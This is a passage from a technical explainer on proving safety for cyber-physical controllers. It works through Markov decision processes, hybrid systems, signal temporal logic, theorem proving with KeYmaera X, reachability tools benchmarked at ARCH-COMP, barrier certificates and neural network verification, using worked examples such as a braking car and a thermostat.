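A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a system that changes in steps, with a probability for each possible change. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. MDPs are also the standard model for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

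Suppose a car's camera misses an obstacle with probability 0.01 at each look. At high speed the car crashes after three misses in a row, and at low speed after five. The chance of a crash is one in a million at high speed and one in 10 billion at low speed. If nobody has verified how the controller picks the car's speed, the safe bound is the worse of the two, one in a million. Algorithms find the worst-case probability for much larger MDPs by working backwards from the bad states and taking the worst action at each state. If the number of states is finite, they can compute this probability exactly.

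Now suppose that the chance of a miss depends on fog and lies anywhere between 0.01 and 0.2. The worst case at high speed is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If we guess that fog is present on a tenth of journeys, the figure falls to about 0.08 per cent, but its accuracy depends on that guess, so the worst case is more useful on a foggy coast.

There is often no neutral way to turn a range of possible values into a probability distribution, even though doing so would simplify the mathematics. Suppose we know only that a car's brakes slow it by between 4 and 8 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, it stops in between 25 and 50 metres. The chance that it stops within 37.5 metres is 67 per cent if every deceleration in the range is equally likely, but 50 per cent if every stopping distance is. Both assumptions seem to express the same ignorance, yet they can't both be right. The range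 alone establishes that the car stops within 50 metres, but not how likely it is to stop within 37.5.

For this reason, Dalrymple says ARIA's models must keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. He calls uncertainty with probabilities Bayesian and uncertainty without them Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, and wants a single framework that represents both.

Among the established frameworks, stochastic hybrid systems come closest to a single model of software and physics. They add chance to hybrid automata, so that a part can fail at a random moment, a reset can draw its value at random, and noise can disturb the state as it follows its differential equation. A model of a power grid with wind farms and failing transformers needs all three features. The exact probability of failure can rarely be computed, so analysts either prove a bound on it or estimate it from many simulated runs.

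| Framework | What it can represent | Uncertainty | What a computer can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Smooth change | Ranges, for example on a disturbance | Exact solutions in simple cases; otherwise approximations or enclosing regions |
| Timed automata | Modes and deadlines | Ranges of timing | Reachability, always, if the constants are rational |
| Restricted rectangular automata | Modes, with each rate in a fixed range | Ranges | Reachability, always, but sometimes very slowly |
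| General hybrid automata | Modes with any differential equations | Ranges | Reachability in some cases, with no method that always works |
| Hybrid programs in dL | The same systems, with a logic for claims about them | Ranges | Proofs, often with human help |
| Markov decision processes | Steps, actions and chance | Probabilities, with a free choice of action | Worst-case probabilities, exactly if the states are finite |
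| Stochastic hybrid systems | Modes, differential equations and chance | Both | Bounds in favourable cases; otherwise estimates |

### Building large models from small ones

Thirty components with two modes each have about a billion combinations of modes, so engineers avoid analysing a grid or even a car as one automaton. They prefer assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has a *contract* that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They prove each contract separately, then check that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee.

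Take two neighbouring rooms, each with its own thermostat and an 18 to 22 degree target. Heat leaks through the shared wall, so the first room's temperature follows

T₁′ = −0.2 (T₁ − w) − 0.2 (T₁ − T₂) + 8u₁

where the outside temperature w has the same limits, and the heater's power u₁ the same rule, as in the one-room example. The first room's contract assumes that the second stays between 18 and 22 degrees, and guarantees the same for itself. At 18 degrees on the coldest night, the first room warms by at least 2.4 degrees an hour. At 22, it cools by at least 2.4. So the contract holds, and by symmetry the second room's does too.

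The assumption is necessary. If the second room were at 0 degrees, the first would lose another 3.6 degrees an hour through the wall, and at 18 degrees it would cool by 1.2 degrees an hour even with its heater at full power.

Each proof can rely on the result of the other because the argument follows the temperatures over time. For either room to leave the range, one has to leave first or both have to leave together. Until that moment both temperatures are in range, so both contracts apply, and any room at the edge is moving back inside. In ordinary logic, the same reasoning would be circular, because "A if B" and "B if A" are both true when A and B are both false.

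However, contracts cover only the interactions that somebody has written down. If both heaters share a fuse, they may blow it together on the coldest night, and neither contract covers electricity. This is a serious weakness in infrastructure, where one failure tends to spread through connections that nobody had thought about.

ARIA's plan for combining models is more ambitious. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis listed five families of modelling language to unify: differential equations, Markov processes, hybrid systems, Petri nets and probabilistic models. Petri nets are diagrams in which tokens move between places, and they are useful for modelling queues and production lines. Dalrymple wanted a language in which people could define modelling languages and then connect models from different ones, so that the kinds of things a model may contain would not be fixed in advance.

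The proposed foundation is category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects, the arrows between them and how arrows chain together. Ammann notes that hybrid automata, Petri nets and electronic circuits are all diagrams of objects and arrows in this sense. She compares the aim with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the mathematical idea behind SQL databases. One of the open questions in the 2024 thesis was whether safety proofs for components could be combined into a proof for the whole system. An April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers, which is on Ammann's reading list, does something similar by using assume-guarantee reasoning to combine the Lyapunov functions of a system's parts. Engineers use Lyapunov functions to show that a system settles down.

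A common language would reduce the need to translate models by hand between tools, which is slow and can introduce mistakes. The undecidability results of Henzinger and colleagues would still apply, because they cover any language that can express every hybrid automaton. The language's practical value will depend on how well the software recognises which parts of a model belong to a class that is easier to analyse. In May 2026, Ammann still described the unified language as something ARIA aimed to deliver.

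### Why a Simulink diagram is not yet a formal model

Most control engineers already have models of their plants, often in Simulink, a commercial program that simulates systems drawn as block diagrams. It would save a great deal of work if those diagrams could serve directly as the models in safety proofs.

A formal model has to define exactly which trajectories are possible. A simulation produces one trajectory for one choice of inputs, and that trajectory is an approximation that depends on the numerical method. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It stops after 40 metres. A crude simulation with one-second steps gives 50 metres if it updates the position before the speed, and 30 metres if it updates the speed first. If an obstacle is 35 metres ahead, the second simulation shows a safe stop, but the real car crashes.

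Smaller steps reduce the error, and at a hundredth of a second both versions are within 10 centimetres of the true value. However, Platzer explains that no number of steps is enough by itself, because an algorithm that checks the state at finitely many moments can't distinguish a safe trajectory from one that passes through the same points and dips into the unsafe region in between. Extra knowledge, such as a limit on how fast the state can change, can rule out the dip. Platzer adds that numerical evaluation alone can't supply such limits. But for a car, an engineer usually has one from physics.

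Simulink diagrams can still be a good starting point. Researchers have written tools that translate some kinds of diagram into hybrid automata or hybrid programs. The proof then applies to the translation, so someone has to check that the translation means the same as the diagram, including details such as the order in which blocks run.

### Stating what counts as safe

The simplest specification is an invariant, such as p < m for the car or a frequency limit for a grid. Invariants cannot express how soon something must happen or how long it may last. For example, a grid operator may accept a frequency of 49.4 hertz for ten seconds but not for ten minutes.

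Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits through its main operators, "always" and "eventually", which each apply over a window of time. For example, if d is the car's distance to the obstacle in metres, two requirements over the first six seconds could be that d is always at least 2 and that d is eventually at most 15. The second requirement prevents the car from meeting the specification by staying far from the obstacle.

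STL also gives each trajectory a score, called its robustness, that measures by how much it meets or fails the specification. (This differs from the robustness of a neural network to small changes in its input.) The score for "d is at least 2" at one moment is d − 2. "Always" takes the lowest score in the window, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts' scores. A positive score means the trajectory meets the specification, and a negative score means it fails.

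Here are the scores for three cars that start 50 metres from the obstacle. The first two are moving at 20 metres a second and brake at 5 metres per second squared:

| Car | Always d ≥ 2 | Eventually d ≤ 15 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once, stops 10 metres away | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Brakes half a second late, stops at the obstacle | −2 | 15 | −2 |
| Stays parked at the start | 48 | −35 | −35 |

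A plain yes or no would not show that the first car had 8 metres to spare and the second was 2 metres short. Test programs search for failures by changing the conditions in whichever direction lowers the score. The score is less meaningful when a specification mixes units. If one part measures distance and another measures an angle, which of them scores lower can depend on whether the distance is in metres or feet.

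An STL score describes one trajectory. When a system involves chance, a specification can instead limit the probability of failure. In Dalrymple's general form, if one condition holds at one moment, the probability that a second condition holds at a later moment must lie within a stated range. The time between the two moments matters because small chances of failure add up over years of operation.

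### Harm relative to doing nothing

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis applies its one-in-10,000 limit on harm by comparing two runs of the model. All random events, including the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, are the same in both runs, but one run has the AI controller and the other has a controller that does nothing. Harm counts only if it occurs with the AI controller and not with the inactive one.

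Overall accident rates aren't enough to check this, because an AI that passes and one that fails can have the same rate. Suppose a passenger comes to harm in 300 of a million cases if the controller does nothing, and in 250 if the AI is in charge. If 200 of those 250 passengers would have come to harm anyway, the AI has caused 50 new cases and passes. If only 100 would have, it has caused 150 new cases and fails.

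Nobody can observe the same real journey both with and without the AI. A trial can measure the 250 and the 300, but their overlap can only be calculated from the model. The specification captures something people care about, since most would object to a machine that saves one person by injuring another. But it depends more on the model than does a simple limit on accidents, which anyone can later check against the accident record.

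### Meeting a specification uselessly

The parked car in the STL table has by far the best safety score. Making OK(p, v) always false produces the same car in the hybrid program. A car that starts at rest then never moves, and the claim [car] p < m is true and simple to prove. The limit on harm relative to doing nothing has the same weakness, because a controller that does nothing causes zero additional harm and so always passes.

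One remedy is to require progress as well. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node* states a safety property and a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, for a vehicle that follows a series of waypoints. In dL, ⟨car⟩ p ≥ g says that at least one run brings the car to a goal g. This rules out the case where OK(p, v) is always false, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will arrive, because a neural network that is free to choose may never make the choices that produce that run. To prove arrival, the model has to include how the controller actually decides, which gives up the advantage of a := *.

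Requiring a system to always make progress can also be wrong. For example, a car should wait if a tree has fallen across the road. It therefore seems sensible to prove that a car is safe and test how well it performs, because arriving late is much less harmful than crashing. This approach is harder to defend for a power grid, where failing to deliver electricity is one of the main harms.

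## How is a safety proof about a closed loop made?

No algorithm can settle every safety question about hybrid systems, so each practical method has limitations. Deduction builds a proof from logical rules and usually needs a person's help. Reachable-set tools calculate where a system can go, but they also include states it can't reach, so they sometimes fail to prove that a safe system is safe. Certificates are functions whose existence proves safety. They are easy to check but can be very hard to find. This section covers controllers that engineers have written by hand, since neural networks add further difficulties.

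### Deduction: proving the braking car safe

The model of the braking car still lacks OK(p, v), the condition under which the controller may choose its own acceleration. As before, the obstacle is at m, the car brakes at b or accelerates at up to A, and ε is the longest time between decisions.

Braking at b from speed v takes v/b seconds and covers v²/2b metres. The car can stop in time only if this is no more than the distance left, or in other words if

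v² ≤ 2b(m − p)

This inequality will be the invariant. The specification p ≤ m is too weak to be the invariant by itself, because it allows states from which a crash is unavoidable.

Because the car's program is a loop, the proof works by induction:

1. The invariant holds at the start. The starting condition has to include it, along with v ≥ 0, A ≥ 0 and b > 0.
2. The invariant implies safety. Since v² is never negative, m − p isn't either.
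3. Each pass through the loop preserves the invariant.

Since a run may stop at any moment, these steps cover the whole journey. (With ≤, the car may stop just touching the obstacle. Using < throughout proves the stricter claim p < m.)

The third step needs an argument for each mode. A stopped car stays where it is, so the invariant stays true. When the car brakes, v² changes at the rate 2v × (−b) = −2bv. The distance m − p shrinks at the rate v, so 2b(m − p) also changes at −2bv. Both sides of the inequality fall equally fast, so it remains true. This argument doesn't require solving the equations of motion, which helps greatly with nonlinear systems. Logicians call a condition proved this way a *differential invariant*.

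In the driving mode the controller could break the invariant, so this is where OK(p, v) comes from. Suppose the car accelerates at A for t seconds. It covers vt + At²/2 metres and reaches the speed v + At. To be able to stop afterwards, it needs

m − p ≥ (vt + At²/2) + (v + At)²/2b

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

m − p ≥ v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt)

The right-hand side grows with both the acceleration and the time, so the worst case is full acceleration for the whole of ε. The condition OK(p, v) is therefore

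m − p ≥ v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

At v = 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, this comes to 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 metres. The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the other 2.8 metres allow for a tenth of a second in which the controller may choose any permitted acceleration. If the controller decided only once a second, the total would be 69.4 metres.

Fulton and Platzer add a bounded disturbance to the acceleration, such as the effect of a slope. If the disturbance can be as large as 1 m/s², then in the worst case the braking rate b falls to 4 m/s², the acceleration A rises to 3 m/s², and the required distance rises to 53.5 metres.

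Their paper also shows why a computer should check such conditions. The printed program leaves the obstacle's position out of the test for accelerating, although a later formula includes it. Under the printed test, a car could accelerate more freely the further it had travelled, regardless of where the obstacle was. This is presumably a misprint, and a human reader could easily miss it, but no sound prover would accept the safety claim for that program.

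### What the prover does and what a person supplies

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, the logic of hybrid programs. It has rules that reduce a claim about a program to claims about its parts:

| To prove that φ holds after every run of | it is enough to prove |
|---|---|
| α; β | that after every run of α, φ holds after every run of β |
| α ∪ β | that φ holds after every run of α and after every run of β |
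| ?H | that H implies φ |
| x := e | φ with e written in place of x |
| α* | the three steps of the induction, for some invariant |

Applying these rules repeatedly, along with others for differential equations, removes the program piece by piece until only statements about real numbers remain. For the braking car, the main one is the inequality for the driving mode. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any such statement that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, but the time needed can grow very rapidly with the number of variables.

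A person writes the model and the specification, and often has to supply the invariant. If the prover cannot complete the proof automatically, the person also writes a script specifying which rules to apply and where.

The best public evidence on how much the prover can do alone comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. It publishes a separate report for each category, and the organisers don't rank the tools. In the theorem-proving category, Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give these results for KeYmaera X:

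| Problems | Total | Proved with a script | Proved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small examples of hybrid programs | 61 | 60 | 50 |
| Nonlinear differential equations | 141 | 101 | 85 |
| Case studies of trains, aircraft and robots | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The automatic score on nonlinear equations was only 59 a year earlier, so automation is improving quickly. The one small example that KeYmaera X couldn't prove even with a script is about progress rather than safety.

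KeYmaera X checked the scripts for the case studies in about nine seconds each on average, and the slowest took 31 seconds. These times exclude writing the scripts, which takes the most effort. The three case studies that needed a script also involve harder arithmetic than the other five.

### Computing every state the system can reach

For a given set of starting states and a limited time, a computer can prove safety without an invariant. It calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in a moment later, then repeats the calculation from that set. It also has to cover the moments between steps. The sets are called *over-approximations* because they may include states that the system can't reach. If none of them contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. If one does, the system may be able to reach that unsafe state, or the state may be there only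 because of the over-approximation.

A car starts between 0 and 1 metres along a road, at 19.5 to 20.5 m/s, and brakes at 5 m/s². After one second it is between 17 and 19 metres along, at 14.5 to 15.5 m/s. The simplest enclosure is a box with those two ranges as its sides. Because a box records only the range of each variable and not the relation between them, it includes a car at 17 metres doing 15.5 m/s. No such car exists, because a car is at 17 metres only if it started at 0 metres and 19.5 m/s, and that car is now doing 14.5 m/s.

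A *zonotope* keeps that relation. It consists of all points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₖgₖ

where c is a centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each α may be anything from −1 to 1. For the braking car after one second, the centre is (18, 15). The uncertainty about the starting position gives the generator (0.5, 0), and the uncertainty about the starting speed gives (0.5, 0.5), since a faster start leaves the car both further along and still faster. Together they describe a parallelogram that contains the reachable states and nothing else. When the equations are linear, a tool only has to move the centre and each generator, and the result is exact.

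The excess in a box can compound from step to step. For example, the state of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction moves in a circle on a graph of position against suitably scaled speed. Suppose the starting states form an upright square one unit wide, and the tool takes steps of an eighth of a turn. After one step, the true set is the same square rotated by 45°, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 units wide. The tool then rotates that whole box, including the corners that no state occupies, and puts a new box around the result. After eight steps, a full turn, the true set is back where it began, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. After a second turn, the box is 256 times as wide as the true set.

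Zonotopes rotate without such growth. But each new disturbance adds generators, so tools limit their number and merge the surplus into a box, which brings back some of the error. If friction also shrank the weight's motion by 30 per cent at each step, the box would change by a factor of 0.7 × √2 ≈ 0.99 and stop growing.

Nonlinear equations are harder because they bend the set. Tools replace the equations with a straight-line or polynomial approximation and enlarge the set to cover the error. The approximation is less accurate over a larger set, so the next set must be enlarged even more. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces stops this cycle but requires many more calculations.

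Mode changes cause another problem. Part of a set of states may satisfy a guard, the condition for switching modes, while the rest doesn't, so the tool has to follow both possibilities. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* for the nonlinear category (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a spacecraft that may abort its approach to a space station at any time within half an hour. The tool Ariadne generated so many branches on this problem that it never finished.

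### What reachability tools managed in 2026

The linear results below come from Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, and the nonlinear results come from Geretti and colleagues. CORA, JuliaReach and DynIbex are tools.

| Problem | Variables | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a block, linear | 125,000 | CORA 1,193 s |
| Heat in a block, linear | 1,000,000 | No tool solved it |
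| Randomly generated, linear | 5,000 | CORA 27 s |
| Vibrating beam under a varying load, linear | 2,000 | CORA 68 s, JuliaReach 869 s |
| Car following a planned path, nonlinear | 10 | JuliaReach 32 s, CORA 152 s, DynIbex 573 s |
| Enzyme reactions with the widest starting set, nonlinear | 7 | From 0.9 s (JuliaReach) to 1,820 s (DynIbex) |
| Small power network after a fault, nonlinear | 15, plus 27 algebraic equations | CORA 299 s; no other tool finished |

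The drop from thousands of variables to about a dozen is the most important result here, because cars, generators and patients are all nonlinear. The figure of 125,000 also makes the tools look more capable than they are. It is the number of points in the block, but only the starting temperature of the heated corner is uncertain. Nothing disturbs the block afterwards, and the specification concerns only the temperature at its centre.

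The random problems are more informative. Developers normally tune their tools to each problem, but Althoff and colleagues observe that most users have neither the knowledge nor the time to do this. The organisers generate these problems on the competition's own server so that nobody can prepare for them, and place the unsafe states close to the reachable set. CORA handled 5,000 variables in under half a minute without manual tuning, while JuliaReach's results stop at 100 variables. But the random systems all settle quickly, so early errors fade, whereas many real systems, including the vibrating beam, have very little damping.

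Hand-tuning is visible in the nonlinear category. On a problem with two coupled oscillators, CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and added two artificial boundaries to shrink the set as it crossed them. Without these, the enclosure would have grown uncontrollably. CORA took 571 seconds and DynIbex took 1,028, but JuliaReach took 0.4. With differences this large, run time is a better measure of how well a tool suits a problem than of how hard the problem is.

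The tools don't always prove the same thing. On the car problem, JuliaReach assumes that each disturbance keeps one unknown value throughout, while the problem allows it to vary. The guarantee it proved in 32 seconds is therefore weaker than the one CORA proved in 152 seconds.

In the power network, one connection point loses power for 0.03 seconds. The CORA analysis showed that within five seconds every possible state is back inside the starting region, so the generators recover. The DynIbex analysis covered only half a second. The network is a standard test case with 14 connection points, while a national grid has thousands.

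Reachability tools normally cover a fixed period, but they can sometimes prove safety for unlimited time. For three vehicles driving in a convoy with unreliable radio, CORA's developers slightly enlarged the reachable set at one moment and checked that the system later came back inside it. After that, the system can only reach states the calculation has already covered, so the vehicles always keep a safe distance. The calculation took 162 seconds.

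Verification can also expose a bad specification. The original spacecraft problem limited the final approach to 0.05 metres a second. A counterexample showed that the controller can exceed this limit, and the organisers raised it to 0.055. Raising the limit is fine for a benchmark, but engineers on a real mission would have to check whether the docking port can withstand the extra speed.

### Certificates: Lyapunov and barrier functions

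A *Lyapunov function* shows that a system settles down to a resting point. It is a function V of the system's state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. Energy often works as V. For example, a swinging pendulum with friction keeps losing energy.

If the heater in the room from the first section is off and the outside temperature is a constant w, the difference x = T − w follows x′ = −0.2x. Let V = x². Its rate of change is 2x × x′ = −0.4x², which is negative unless x is zero. So the room's temperature drifts towards the outside temperature, and we can prove this without solving the equation.

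Safety needs something weaker than settling down. A *barrier function* B has to meet three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B is decreasing wherever B = 0.

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to carry B up through zero, and the last condition prevents this. For the thermostat and its range of 18 to 22 degrees, let

B = (T − 20)² − 4

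B is zero at 18 and 22, negative between them and positive outside. Its rate of change is 2(T − 20) × T′. At both edges the temperature moves back inside at 2.4 degrees an hour or more, so B falls by at least 4 × 2.4 = 9.6 an hour. All the conditions hold, so the system is safe forever.

The last condition must require B to be decreasing where B = 0. If it only required B not to be increasing there, B = x³ would pass for a system with x′ = 1, because its rate of change, 3x², is zero at x = 0. Yet x moves steadily from −1 to 1, crossing the barrier. The weaker condition is sound if it holds everywhere, not just where B = 0. The braking car meets this version while it brakes, because B = v² − 2b(m − p) stays constant.

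In *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, Panja and Platzer (2025) class barrier certificates as a kind of differential invariant and consider invariants the key to safety over unlimited time.

### Searching for a barrier

A barrier for the thermostat is easy to guess. For larger systems, a program can fix a form for the barrier, such as a polynomial of degree four, and solve for the coefficients. It needs a quick way to ensure that a polynomial never goes negative, and one way is to require the polynomial to be a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is never negative. Standard optimisation software can search for coefficients that put every barrier condition in this form.

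*PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) presents a tool that does this for polynomial systems and tries barriers of several degrees at once. The tool entered ARCH-COMP for the first time in 2026 and dealt with two of the seven nonlinear problems. It couldn't attempt the car, whose equations contain sines and cosines, and it doesn't yet handle changes of mode. The method also needs much more computation as systems grow. A polynomial of degree four has 330 coefficients in 7 variables, 3,876 in 15 and 316,251 in 50. When the search fails, the system may still be safe, because a barrier of higher degree or another form may exist.

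The enzyme problem shows the strength of certificates. In 4.4 seconds, PRoTECT found a barrier that proves the system never enters the unsafe region. The reachability tools verified safety for the 20 time units the problem required. KeYmaera X verified only the first 0.1 time units and needed 23 million proof steps.

But on a different chemical reaction, deduction did far better. The task was to bound the sum of three concentrations, using equations that are hard to simulate because some reactions are much faster than others. When the three equations are added together, every term cancels, so the sum never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds for all reaction rates at once. The reachability tools took from 25 seconds to nearly two hours for each set of rates, and obtained only approximate bounds. Deduction can have this advantage only when a useful invariant, such as the constant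 sum here, exists and somebody finds it.

### Bounding a probability with a supermartingale

When the system involves chance, B may sometimes rise, as long as it doesn't rise on average. B is then a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never more than its present value. If B is also never negative, at most γ at the start, and at least 1 in every unsafe state, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most γ.

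Suppose a voltage disturbance of size x doubles each second with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. Its expected next size is (1/3)(2x) + (2/3)(x/2) = x. If it starts at 1 and any size of 100 or more is unsafe, let B = x/100. Then γ = 0.01, so the chance of ever reaching an unsafe size is at most 1 per cent.

The bound holds because, if each run is frozen at the moment it becomes unsafe, the average of B over all runs never rises above 0.01. B is at least 1 for every unsafe run and never negative for any run, so at most one run in a hundred can be unsafe. In this example, the exact probability is 1/128, about 0.8 per cent, so the bound is close. It can be much looser in other cases.

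This works for unlimited time only if the disturbances die away. In a room with constant random draughts, the temperature will eventually leave the safe range. For such systems, the proof can let B rise by up to c per step on average, and the bound after n steps becomes γ + cn. With γ = 0.001, c = 0.000001 and one step a minute, the bound is 0.24 per cent after a day and 53 per cent after a year.

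### Choosing between the methods

| | Deduction | Reachable sets | Barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | Usually few, because the final arithmetic gets too hard | Thousands if linear, about 15 if nonlinear | 7 in the 2026 competition |
| Nonlinear equations | Yes, if the arithmetic is manageable | Yes, but errors grow with the size of the set | Sum-of-squares search needs polynomials |
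| Time covered | Unlimited | Usually a fixed period | Unlimited, except under persistent random noise |
| Human effort | Finding invariants, often writing scripts | Tuning step sizes, splitting sets | Choosing the form of the function |
| Software to trust | A small core and large arithmetic solvers | Most of the tool | A checker, if someone rechecks the result exactly |

Another advantage of deduction is that the condition for the braking car is a formula in b, A and ε, so a manufacturer that fits better brakes only has to put in a new number. A reachability tool would normally have to redo its analysis. But reachability suits questions such as whether this car can complete this lane change in the next few seconds, which nobody would want to prove by hand.

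The amount of trusted software differs more than the table shows. KeYmaera X passes every proof step through a core that had about 1,700 lines of code when the tool came out in 2015, so a mistake elsewhere in the prover shouldn't produce a false theorem. The arithmetic solvers it relies on, Z3 and Wolfram's, are far larger, and Wolfram's code isn't public. Mitsch and colleagues report that a verified replacement is under development.

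A bug in 2026 shows how this kind of design fails. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) records that KeYmaera X took 27 seconds to prove part of the car problem in 2025. That proof covered the limits on steering and acceleration but not collisions. The developers later introduced the bug when they moved the program to a new version of its programming language. The proof still ran to the end, but a final check found that the proved statement didn't exactly match the original claim, and the tool rejected it. The developers lost a result, but a false proof of safety would have been much worse.

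A mistake almost anywhere in a reachability tool's set calculations could make an enclosure too small. Rounding could do the same, because computers store most numbers to about 16 digits and the errors can add up over thousands of steps. Geretti and colleagues describe Ariadne, DynIbex and JuliaReach as controlling for rounding, but make no such claim for CORA, the only tool that finished the power network problem.

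Independent reruns offer some reassurance, but they use the same code and so would reproduce any mistake in it. *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) lists five of the six nonlinear tools as repeatable. KeYmaera X isn't on that list, and no tool for systems with random behaviour took part.

Barrier functions can avoid most of this problem, because anyone can check the finished polynomial's conditions with exact arithmetic, and then nobody has to trust the software that found it. For the coupled oscillators, PRoTECT's optimisation software was numerically unstable, and the barrier it found meets the conditions only to within one part in ten million, so an exact check could still reject it.

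## What changes when the controller is a neural network?

The proofs so far relied on a control rule that a person wrote and could explain. A neural network's rule comes from training and is spread over thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret individually. But once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can still prove things about it.

Most networks in this field consist of *ReLU units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. The thermostat's controller is in fact a network with two units:

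u = ReLU((22 − T)/4) − ReLU((18 − T)/4)

Below 18 degrees, both units are active and the difference is 1. Between 18 and 22, only the left-hand unit is active, and above 22, neither is.

Suppose training had produced the network instead, with weights that nobody chose. With −10 degrees outside, a heater at 0.7 of full power just holds the room at 18 degrees. With 10 degrees outside, 0.3 just holds it at 22. If the controller updates every three minutes, a room that is at least 0.3 degrees inside the range can't leave it before the next update. So the room stays in range if

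- u ≥ 0.7 for every T from 18 to 18.3, and
- u ≤ 0.3 for every T from 21.7 to 22.

These conditions concern the network alone, and a program called a network verifier can check them.

The argument also assumes that u lies between 0 and 1. In a traditional controller, a saturation block often enforces such limits by clipping values to that range. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compared 31 traditional controllers with 31 AI-enabled ones. Such blocks were largely absent from the AI-enabled ones, although practitioners expected to find them. Without the block, a verifier has to derive the same limits from the network's weights.

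### Bounding a network's output

The simplest method, interval propagation, computes the range of each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. For T between 18 and 18.3, the left-hand thermostat unit outputs between 0.925 and 1, and the other unit outputs 0. So u is at least 0.925, above the required 0.7.

Intervals can give loose bounds when several units depend on the same input. For example, a network might compute f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) using two separate units, for x between −1 and 1. The result is always 0. But each unit's output ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic only shows that the difference is between −1 and 1. Like the box around the braking car's states, this calculation loses the relation between two quantities.

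Linear bound propagation keeps part of that relation by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. So f(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by symmetry at least −1/2. Any lower line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is valid, and modern verifiers search for the slope that gives the tightest bound.

Splitting into cases removes the remaining error. If x is positive, both units output x, and x − x = 0. If x is negative or zero, both output 0. The verifier bounds each case separately and proves that f is exactly 0. On larger networks, this procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound and, if it is too loose, splits the problem on one unit or one input. It drops each case once a bound settles it. α,β-CROWN works this way on graphics processors. According to *The 7th International Verification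 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it won the field's yearly competition in 2025 and 2026.

For smaller networks, a verifier can also write every unit exactly as a set of constraints. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d), with d equal to 0 or 1

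Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. An optimisation program then looks for an input that meets all the constraints and breaks the specification. If no such input exists, the specification holds.

Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 units could produce up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of these cases in practice. But deciding whether some input breaks the specification is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

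Verifying a neural network can be hard because ReLU units can encode logic puzzles. Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if at least one of them is true and 1 if all are false. ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out the values in between. With enough of these units, a network can represent any 3-SAT puzzle, so a verifier that was always fast would solve every such puzzle quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 networks built on this principle. Their creator knew the right answers in advance, so the networks can also be used to find bugs in verifiers.

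### The aircraft that became a test case

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions and advises a manoeuvre. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. Researchers compressed its large lookup tables into 45 neural networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

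In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked ten properties of these networks with the program Reluplex. One property forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex adjusted a candidate solution until it satisfied every ReLU constraint, and split a unit into cases only when the adjustments kept failing. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Their competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks.

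None of the ten properties establishes that the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on how they move after each advisory, which the network doesn't model.

### A proof for unlimited time, and 113,874 regions of failure

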